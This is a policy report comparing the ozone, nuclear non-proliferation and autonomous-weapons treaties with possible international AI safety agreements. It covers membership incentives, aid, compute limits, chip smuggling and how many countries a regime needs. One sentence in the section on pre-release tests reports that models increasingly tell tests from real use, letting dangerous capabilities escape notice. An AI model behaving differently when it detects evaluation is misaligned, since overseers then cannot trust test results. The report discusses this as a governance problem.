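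The best study of the ozone treaty's membership is Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016). Almost every country eventually joined, so Wagner studied how long each one took. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and its decision can depend on who has already joined. He fitted the model to the actual ratification dates, then removed one influence at a time to see how the dates would change.

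Bellelli and colleagues summarise his results. Countries joined 208 days (12%) sooner on average because others were joining. Trade ties shortened the wait by 11%, which would be roughly six months. Fairness and fear of a damaged reputation also played a part, but trade seems to have mattered most. These estimates depend on how well the model describes the way governments decide. They cover only when countries joined, so they don't show that any country would have stayed out forever without the trade limits.

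Eric Neumayer's work in the same survey makes the trade explanation more convincing. He compared six environmental treaties and found that a country's level of trade mattered for the three with trade restrictions, including the Montreal Protocol, but not for the other three. If trading countries were generally more cooperative, trade should have mattered for all six.

The effect of money is harder to isolate because donors prefer to finance governments that already want to act. Comparing countries that received money with countries that didn't would therefore make the money look more effective than it was. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing treaties, because a single willing country can't easily cause a treaty to include financial help. Gabriele Spilker and Vally Koubi studied 220 treaties and 162 countries, and found that countries were more likely to ratify a treaty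 that offered financial or technical help to developing countries. But negotiators may offer help mainly in treaties that donors care about, and those donors may also press other countries to join. Spilker and Koubi accounted for how strict each treaty was and how hard it was for each parliament to approve it, but they couldn't rule out this explanation.

The evidence that the Multilateral Fund drew countries into the Montreal Protocol is mostly timing. China and India joined after governments agreed on the Fund. Other things changed at about the same time, including the growing membership, which made the Protocol's trade limits more harmful to countries outside it. But China and India made their own CFCs, so they were among the countries least exposed to those limits, and money is the more plausible explanation for why they joined. Trade limits probably mattered more for small importers.

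Bellelli and colleagues describe two other findings relevant to AI. A study of 200 treaties found that tighter obligations reduced membership but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of outside checks on AI developers, though few of those treaties involved secrets as valuable as a frontier model. The second finding is about the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, which the European Union supported and the United States opposed. The more a country depended on one of them economically or diplomatically, the more closely its decision on the protocol followed that power's position. Countries that depend on American or Chinese AI could behave the same way.

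### Did climate finance change what countries did?

The effect of climate finance on national targets is much less certain. Finance may lead a country to set more ambitious targets, but ambitious targets may also attract finance, and a competent environment ministry would help with both. Two studies of narrower programmes separate these explanations fairly well, but they reach different conclusions.

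Under Kyoto, rich countries could meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Raphael Calel and colleagues looked for wind farms in India that received credits but were better investments than others that companies had built without credits. They found that at least 52% of the credits went to wind farms that would very likely have been built anyway. Buyers could use these credits to emit more at home, so the credits probably raised total emissions.

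Norway's agreement with Guyana worked better. From 2009, Norway offered up to $250 million if Guyana kept its forest loss low. Anand Roopsind and colleagues used a weighted mix of similar countries to estimate how much tree cover Guyana would have lost without the agreement. They found that it lost 35% less than this estimate between 2010 and 2015. Losses rose again after the payments ended. This is good evidence that payment for results can work, but Guyana was a willing partner with little deforestation to begin with, so we can infer little about how a government with strong reasons to refuse would respond.

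Neither study tests whether general climate finance leads governments to set stronger targets or meet existing ones. The current cuts may make this easier to test, because the United States withdrew for domestic political reasons, not because recipients had become less ambitious. Researchers could compare countries that relied heavily on American money with similar countries that relied on other donors. If finance matters, the first group should weaken or miss its targets more often.

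### How well does the comparison fit AI?

**Producers.** A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer develop frontier AI. This should make an AI agreement easier to negotiate and check, but the ozone agreement also had American support. In the 1980s, the US government and the country's largest CFC producer, DuPont, both backed an international treaty. American companies expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. The US government now rejects global governance of AI, so having few producers helps less than it would with US support.

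In the ozone talks, rich countries had a clear reason to pay China and India to join, because both were on their way to becoming huge producers of ozone-depleting chemicals. Most countries with little AI capacity, by contrast, are not about to build frontier models, so paying them to join an AI safety agreement would mainly help against misuse.

DeSombre shows that replacements for CFCs weren't ready in 1987, though people often assume they were. DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Companies announced the first competitively priced substitutes for some uses in 1988. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) finds that the protocol's limits led to a large increase in research on alternatives. An AI agreement could similarly encourage research on safer models, so the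 lack of such models today isn't a good reason to delay an agreement.

However, chemists knew they needed a chemical that would cool a refrigerator without destroying ozone. Nobody can yet specify a safe frontier model so exactly. The useful abilities are also often the dangerous ones, since a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help either a defender or an attacker. For some uses that don't require hacking skill, such as answering a health ministry's questions about malaria, an older or smaller model is already a reasonable substitute.

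Governments can measure CFCs in tonnes, weight them by the damage they do to the ozone layer, and compare national reports with the amount in the air. Even so, cheating was common. Smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, and the industry estimated that up to 20% of the CFCs in use in the mid-1990s came from the black market. Scientists still detect more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries report. In November 2026, members of the Montreal Protocol could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations, most of which would have gone to the Global South.

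Chips and data centres are physical and can be counted, although smugglers also move chips. Capabilities are much harder to measure, and copying a model, unlike emitting a gas, leaves nothing in the atmosphere to detect. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on inspectors and testers, which many countries don't have.

The first limits on CFCs in developing countries took effect in July 1999, almost 12 years after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. A similar delay would be far too long for AI.

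The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its rules would be useful in an AI treaty. Two-thirds of the members, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can vote to speed up an existing phase-out. The change binds every member six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Members used this procedure to replace the original 50% cut in CFCs by 1999 with a full phase-out by 1996. An AI treaty with such a procedure could update its testing thresholds relatively quickly, without members having to negotiate a new treaty. It would be hard to persuade the United States or China to accept this, because other countries could then outvote them on their most valuable technology.

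The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whereas most proposals for AI aid would help countries use more of a technology that can be dangerous. Chips, open-weight models and training could improve health care in Malawi, but they could also give criminals there better tools. The ozone treaty had a milder version of this problem. It gave developing countries a ten-year delay, during which countries expanded chemical production that the Fund later paid to close.

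The danger depends on what donors pay for. A fund for AI could copy the rule on extra costs and pay only the added cost of using a system safely. If Kenya's health ministry was going to buy its Swahili chatbot anyway, the fund would cover the $24,000 test and later repeats, but not the chatbot. Such a grant would add very little risk, but it wouldn't help a country like Malawi much if its main complaint is that it can't afford AI.

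## What do nuclear and autonomous-weapons talks show?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them, yet 191 states belong. This inequality hasn't driven members out, but it has probably made some less willing to accept stricter inspections. In talks on autonomous weapons, most countries with little military AI have supported new rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel have opposed binding ones.

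### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows nuclear weapons only for members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that no nuclear material goes missing from civilian facilities.

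Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons got two things in return for pledging not to acquire them. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and asks countries that have it to help. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, with no deadline. The commitment to negotiate is harder to check than the pledge not to acquire weapons, because inspectors can weigh a country's uranium but can't measure whether a government is negotiating in good faith.

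Many governments called the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty discriminatory from the start. Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, and didn't join until 1995. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel doesn't confirm it. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn. In 1963, US President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

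### How the complaints of unfairness grew

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, and agreeing on common conditions for nuclear sales. Developing countries complained that the suppliers had written these rules among themselves and could now refuse technology that Article IV seemed to promise.

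In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, but it could now buy reactors much as members could. This gave governments that had given up the bomb in return for peaceful technology reason to question what they had gained by joining.

Plants that make reactor fuel can also make the material for a bomb, so exporters have tried to limit these plants too. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes several American proposals, including a "Gold Standard" for cooperation agreements, under which the buyer promises not to make its own fuel. The United Arab Emirates accepted those terms in 2009. Brazil would give up much more by accepting them because it enriches its own uranium.

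The strongest evidence that unfairness harms cooperation comes from the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, was running a secret weapons programme at sites it had never declared. The protocol allows inspectors to ask for more information, visit more sites at short notice and take samples that can reveal hidden nuclear work. Roughly 140 countries have brought it into force, but Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not.

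Brazil's 2008 defence strategy rejected any further restrictions under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament. But Brazil also wants to protect its enrichment technology and nuclear submarine programme from outsiders, so the disarmament complaint may be partly a pretext. Egypt points to Israel, which has faced no comparable inspections because it never joined the treaty.

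The nuclear powers can reply that they have already disarmed substantially, since the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 now. But the United States and Russia made most of those cuts, largely through agreements with each other, and New START, the last treaty that limited their arsenals, has expired. China is expanding its arsenal. Scheinman (2021) describes a long dispute over whether faster disarmament would make other countries more willing to tighten the rules. Supporters of arms control generally expect it would, but Brazil is one of the few countries to have stated in writing that its agreement to tighter rules depends on disarmament.

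### The 2026 review conference

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. Their conference in New York in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, and they won't hold another until 2031. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

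The previous two conferences also failed over regional conflicts. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2015 the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on creating a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Only the 2015 dispute was closely connected to unequal treatment, because Arab governments had long wanted the zone in part to address Israel's weapons.

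The nuclear powers acted as a bloc on disarmament in 2026, despite disagreeing about much else. Flatoff and Kimball write that all five worked to remove specific commitments from the draft, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the lost passages included references to the urgency of disarmament, not using nuclear weapons first, and keeping humans in control of them. The other members saved a passage supporting the nuclear test ban that the United States had tried to delete.

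Afterwards, Ireland complained on behalf of Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility. We can't tell whether the six countries would have blocked the thinner text, because the conference president never put it to a decision. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural agreement on strengthening future reviews.

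Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other countries would keep their promises if disarmament stalled. Almost all of those countries have kept them so far. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains legally binding however badly a review conference goes, and a country that left would also have to worry about what its neighbours might build.

### A treaty without the nuclear powers

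Frustrated countries tried a different approach in 2017, when 122 of them voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. By October 2025, 95 countries had signed it and 74 had joined, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has signed or joined, so the treaty has not legally required any of them to give up a weapon.

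Alliances seem to predict countries' positions on the nuclear weapons ban better than a lack of weapons does. In December 2025 the General Assembly endorsed the ban by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so at least 36 countries voted against a ban on weapons they didn't have. Many countries outside the ban rely on American protection, including Japan, the only country to have suffered atomic attacks in war, and Norway, which helped launch the Call for Control of frontier AI.

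### Did the treaty stop countries from seeking the bomb?

The small number of nuclear powers doesn't prove that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, because many members never wanted a bomb. Costa Rica has no army and would presumably have stayed non-nuclear without the treaty. If most members were like Costa Rica, the treaty would look effective even if it had changed nothing.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used governments' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to accept such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing treaty members with non-members in yearly country data from 1970 onwards. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, they think this is because the treaty gives governments better information about one another, which makes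 cheating riskier, and because domestic politics also encourages compliance.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it depends on whether a government's attitude to other treaties reveals what it wants from nuclear weapons. A government might join agreements on trade and whaling and still want a bomb. There are also few cases to study, since perhaps a dozen countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons since 1970. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies with varied results and discusses whether statistics can answer the question at all.

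### Did technical aid help weapons programmes?

Peaceful nuclear aid is the closest thing in the treaty to capacity-building. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme helps countries with projects that range from cancer treatment to uranium mining. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) used data on these projects since 1972 to test whether countries that received them were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. It found a substantial link between receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium into reactor fuel and deal with it afterwards, and pursuing weapons.

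One argument is that help with the nuclear fuel cycle makes a weapons programme cheaper. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with uranium, so its requests could be an early sign of its plans rather than a cause of them. Either explanation would justify checking fuel-cycle projects more carefully than radiotherapy machines.

Other researchers are less worried about nuclear aid. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that civil nuclear cooperation can hold back a developing country's weapons capacity, because scientists with foreign contacts find it easier to leave or to resist their government's plans. A nuclear power programme also makes a country easier to monitor and gives it more to lose from sanctions. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes such effects largely to governments that feared the spread of weapons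 and acted to prevent it, which suggests that the aid was fairly safe because of their precautions.

The IAEA has to help countries use nuclear technology peacefully and also catch those that cheat. Roberts, in *Can IAEA safeguards work if nuclear power grows*, says it isn't clear which of the agency's goals should come first, and that the conflict between them sometimes slows the adoption of new inspection tools. An AI agency that gave countries computing power and also inspected how they used it could have the same problem. Its staff might hesitate to accuse a government they were trying to persuade to take part.

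### Was it the bargain or superpower pressure?

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the official bargain matters less than it appears to. In their account, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries, including their own allies, non-nuclear because both gained from it. They could offer protection, withhold it or threaten to punish a country that pursued nuclear weapons.

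The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this. In 1967, in the middle of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons programme and cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea depended on American troops for its defence, and it ratified the treaty in 1975.

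Pressure also explains better than the bargain why only North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If countries stayed non-nuclear mainly in return for disarmament, several should have left after decades of disappointment. Access to peaceful nuclear technology could have kept some of them in, and others may have preferred a world in which their rivals had no bomb. Argentina and Brazil, for example, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, which gave each assurance about its neighbour. That assurance would have been attractive even without American pressure or the nuclear powers' promise to disarm.

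If Coe and Vaynman are right, an understanding between the United States and China would do more for AI safety than a fairer offer to everyone else. That isn't very encouraging at the moment, since the two governments disagree about global AI governance. Such an understanding could also leave other countries with rules they had no part in writing, a complaint Argentina made about the nuclear treaty.

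### Talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

Regional groups of developing countries asked early for binding rules on autonomous weapons. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023 and called for urgent negotiations on a treaty. The Caribbean Community issued its own declaration that September, and West African states made a similar appeal in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. Latin American governments had also favored binding rules in 1967, when they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their region.

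UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons have had broad and steady support. The first vote, in December 2023, was 152 in favour and four against, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The number in favour rose to 166 in December 2024 and was 164 a year later. In October 2026 it was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions express concern and encourage talks but don't restrict any weapon.

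Members of the convention found it easier to agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons than on duties. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining these weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

Agreement was harder to reach at the review conference in Geneva that November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported such an agreement or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up 77% of its members. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already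 cover these weapons.

The members finally gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They left open whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments hadn't agreed to start treaty negotiations. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* quotes a diplomat as saying that "the military powers managed to impose many obstacles". Three days after the conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres again called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

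### Do countries with less military AI want stricter rules?

There is no good public ranking of countries by military AI capability, because governments keep much of it secret. Possession of nuclear weapons is a very rough substitute, since most of the nine nuclear-armed countries also have advanced military technology. The table compares how those nine and the other 184 UN members voted at the United Nations in December 2025.

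| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Nuclear-armed countries against | Other countries against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | 4 of 9: Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 2 of 184: Belarus, Burundi |
| Military uses of AI | 167, 5, 5 | 4 of 9: Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 1 of 184: Burundi |
| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 118, 9, 44 | 6 of 9: the same four, Britain and France | 3 of 184: Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic |

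Nuclear-armed countries were far more likely to vote against all three resolutions. The resolution on nuclear command is the weakest test, because its demand for human control applies directly to countries with nuclear weapons. The difference in votes on autonomous weapons is harder to dismiss, since any country could build or buy them.

Capacity doesn't explain every vote. Britain and France have advanced armed forces, but neither opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons nor abstained. Burundi, one of the world's poorest countries, opposed all three texts. China and Türkiye, which make and export military drones, abstained on autonomous weapons, but so did Nicaragua. Poland also abstained, perhaps because it borders Russia and Ukraine and doesn't want to rule out a weapon it might need.

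Changes in a country's votes over time are more revealing, because its capacity changes slowly. The United States voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN committee in November 2023, when China, Israel and Iran abstained, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). Two years later it voted against the third. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports the same switch between 2024 and 2025 on the broader military AI resolution. American military AI didn't become less capable in between, but the country had a new president. India moved in the other direction, voting against the first resolution on autonomous weapons but neither voting against nor abstaining in December 2025.

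Mali also voted against the first resolution in December 2023, even though West African states asked for a treaty a few months later. Its military government relied on Russian fighters and was using Turkish drones against insurgents. Its vote could reflect dependence on Russia, an interest in keeping weapons such as drones legal even if it couldn't develop them itself, or both.

Rich countries are also prominent among those that want stricter rules. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists 21 countries that submitted the draft resolution. Eleven (52%) were from the Global South, including Brazil, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, and most of the others were small European countries such as Austria and Ireland. The Global South makes up roughly two-thirds of the UN's members, so it was underrepresented. Leading a campaign takes diplomats and lawyers, so poor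 countries may support a treaty without having the staff to push for it.

Countries with less military AI generally support stricter rules, which fits the idea that they want protection from technology they can't control. Their support is only moderately good evidence of this, however, because most of them would give up very little. Costa Rica, for example, has no army that could use an autonomous weapon. The position of a government that is fighting insurgents and could buy cheap autonomous drones would be stronger evidence. The talks in 2027 and 2028 may provide such cases once governments have to discuss specific bans.

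### Where the comparisons stop fitting civilian AI

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides countries more by whether they are allowed to have nuclear weapons than by whether they could build them. Japan, Sweden and West Germany had the industry to make a bomb, so their promises not to make one were valuable to the nuclear powers. Countries with little AI capacity would have much less to offer in a similar bargain, because they couldn't train a frontier model anyway.

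Rules on frontier AI would also mainly restrict those ahead in the technology, which are two countries and a handful of companies. The nuclear treaty puts most of the burden on the many countries without weapons, which inspectors visit regularly. Its closest equivalent to frontier AI rules is Article VI, in which countries that already have the weapons promise to hold disarmament talks. Members complain about Article VI more than any other part of the treaty, and it has no inspectors and no deadline.

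Nuclear material is easier than AI to sort into peaceful and dangerous forms. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Frontier AI models have no measure equivalent to enrichment. Chips are more like uranium because they are physical and scarce, which is one reason governments control their export.

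Private ownership adds another difficulty. Governments can dismantle the nuclear weapons they own, but most frontier models belong to companies, which earn more when more countries use them. A government would therefore have to impose its promise on businesses that can lobby against it. But because those companies want foreign customers, poorer countries have some influence that they never had over nuclear arsenals.

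Autonomous weapons use AI, but the talks about them have little connection to those on civilian AI. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that military uses are outside the Dialogue's mandate. Some governments also take different positions in the two sets of talks. China abstained in a December 2025 vote on autonomous weapons but calls for global governance of civilian AI.

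A poor country gives up few development benefits by rejecting autonomous weapons, but strict rules on civilian AI could delay a tool that its clinics or farmers need. Developing countries would therefore probably restrict AI in general less than their votes on autonomous weapons suggest. Nigeria neither voted against the December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons nor abstained, yet nine months later it resisted putting risk first in civilian AI.

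## Does an AI safety regime need every country?

Some parts of a safety regime need only a few countries, while others need nearly all of them. The United States and China could limit the training of the most powerful models largely by themselves if the main chip-making countries helped. Incident reports and action against criminals have to come from every country where people use AI. The regime also needs more countries over time, because abilities that only a few companies can offer today soon become cheap and widespread.

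### The case for a small agreement

The United States and China have about 80% of the world's AI compute and almost all the frontier developers, so a limit that both accepted would cover nearly everyone able to break it. The chip supply chain is also concentrated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories needed to make AI chips at fewer than 20. American companies design most of these chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, South Korean companies supply most of the memory, and Dutch and Japanese companies sell essential equipment. Six governments, including China's, therefore have jurisdiction over most AI compute and the main companies in the chip supply chain.

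*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a strict version of this idea. Its coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (individual calculations), a limit well below current practice. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Chinese company Moonshot used almost six times that amount for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI used about 500 times that amount for Grok 4. To check compliance, members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

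A small group could also change its rules faster than a UN conference, and it would suffer less from the free riding that, in theory, makes large coalitions unstable. It could include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but would probably be left out of a UN treaty because it isn't a UN member. China would object to Taiwan signing an agreement, but Taiwan could apply the rules through its own export licences without signing.

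Even a small agreement might be hard to reach. It depends most on the United States and China, which disagreed most sharply at the Security Council. The United States has rejected global governance, so it might find a narrow deal with China more acceptable than a UN institution, but it would still have to restrain its own companies.

### How quickly do capabilities spread?

The case for wide membership depends partly on how soon others gain the capabilities that frontier companies have. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score on 3 December 2026 that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

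The lag seems longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures it for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which adds that users can remove an open model's guardrails. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so the companies' unreleased models may be further ahead.

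These lags don't by themselves show that every country has to join. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese and American companies, so those two governments could restrict their release. If China alone had done so, the lag in early December would have been about six months instead of three, because Amazon's model would have been the best available. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and its misuse then becomes a problem for every country.

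The cost of using AI at a given level of ability also falls very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score falls 13-fold each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for about 0.04 cents a question. If costs fell 13-fold a year, a fraud campaign that needs $10,000 worth of AI today would need about $770 worth in a year and $60 worth in two. The real fall would probably be slower, because prices drop fastest just after a capability first appears and the estimate is based on benchmarks rather than tasks like fraud.

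A limit on training has a similar problem. Developers keep finding better methods and data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The strict proposal would allow a group to keep at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for an equally capable model tenfold each year, training one would take six months after the first year and 18 days after the second. If they only halved it each year, training would still take 15 months after two years. At a rate in the middle of this range, almost any country or well-funded group would soon be able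 to train a model at today's limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to police than a data centre.

The number of countries needed depends on which danger an agreement is meant to prevent. A few governments may be enough if the danger comes from the most capable model in the world at any given time, as with loss of control, and as long as the frontier requires huge data centres. But if the danger comes from any model that reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the number of countries needed will grow every year.

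### Could developers move elsewhere?

A developer could try to escape a training limit by moving to a country outside the agreement. For now, few countries could host its training. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Most are in the United States, but two are in Johor, Malaysia.

Other countries are building quickly. A property consultancy expects data-centre capacity in the Middle East to grow from 1.2 GW at the end of 2025 to 3.2 GW in 2027, mainly because of very large sites in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Middle East AI News' *Middle East data centre growth to outstrip global markets*. Voltgrid News' *India Data Center Pipeline Rises 14.3% to 80 Facilities, Mumbai 42.5%* (2026) reports that 27 of the 80 data centres in India's pipeline are above 0.1 GW. Moodley's *AI energy race in India reshapes global landscape*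 (2026) gives a projection of about 6.5 GW for India by the end of the decade. These regional figures cover data centres of all kinds, so the capacity for AI is smaller. Microsoft plans 2.3 GW at a single site in Wisconsin, about as much as the forecast for the whole Middle East in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Moving would also be expensive. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, estimate that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in one year, and a company that left would have to abandon or sell much of what it had built. The company itself would have to move, or a new one start up abroad, because the United States could apply its limit to American companies wherever they trained, including in a rented data centre in Abu Dhabi.

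An unregulated "compute haven" would need chips, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the chip-supplying states could refuse to sell it their best ones. This is probably the best answer to the relocation argument, but it has two weaknesses. A haven could stock up before the ban, and those chips would keep working for years. Smugglers could also supply it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, $3 billion would buy about 96,000. Those would have under 7% of the computing power of the largest American site, too little to support a rival at the frontier, but they would fill 6,000 clusters small enough to escape monitoring under the strict proposal.

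### Which countries does each task need?

| Task | Countries it needs | Effect if another country stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | The United States and China, then other countries with large data centres | Small now, but larger each year |
| Pre-release tests | Countries with frontier developers, and a few with strong testing institutes | Testers may miss failures in its languages |
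| Chip tracking | The six in the chip supply chain, and countries that chips pass through | Serious if it becomes a smuggling route |
| Incident reports | Every country where people use the systems | Failures there go unrecorded |
| Response to misuse | Nearly every country | Attackers gain a safe base |
| Rules for deployment | Each country, for its own market | Its own people lose protection |

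A lower limit on training compute needs more member countries, which makes it harder to agree on. Among the models for which Epoch AI has published estimates, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover Grok 4 but neither GPT-5 nor any of the Chinese models. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also cover models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral AI in France, so both countries would have to join.

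Pre-release tests need the developer's home government because only that government can easily force the developer to give testers access to a model. Other governments can supply language experts without formally joining the regime. But tests can't replace reports from users. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

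A small group of countries seems well suited to tracking chips until they leave the factory, but after that it needs help from other countries. Malaysia doesn't make frontier models or the most advanced AI chips, but the smuggling figures suggest that tracking would fail without its customs officers. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that AI standards need enforcement or they will only be "strong on paper", according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). A chip register would likewise need officers to check shipments against it at the port.

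Incident reporting would still be useful if only some countries took part, because a report from Ghana can warn Kenya even if Nigeria sends none. At the same meeting, Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, called transparency and incident reporting the most important infrastructure to build. He said that 25 organisations in nine countries had reported under a voluntary code of conduct that began with the G7 group of rich democracies. Those reports describe how the organisations manage risk. They can't cover what happens when a hospital in Lagos uses an open-weight model, because the developer can't observe that use.

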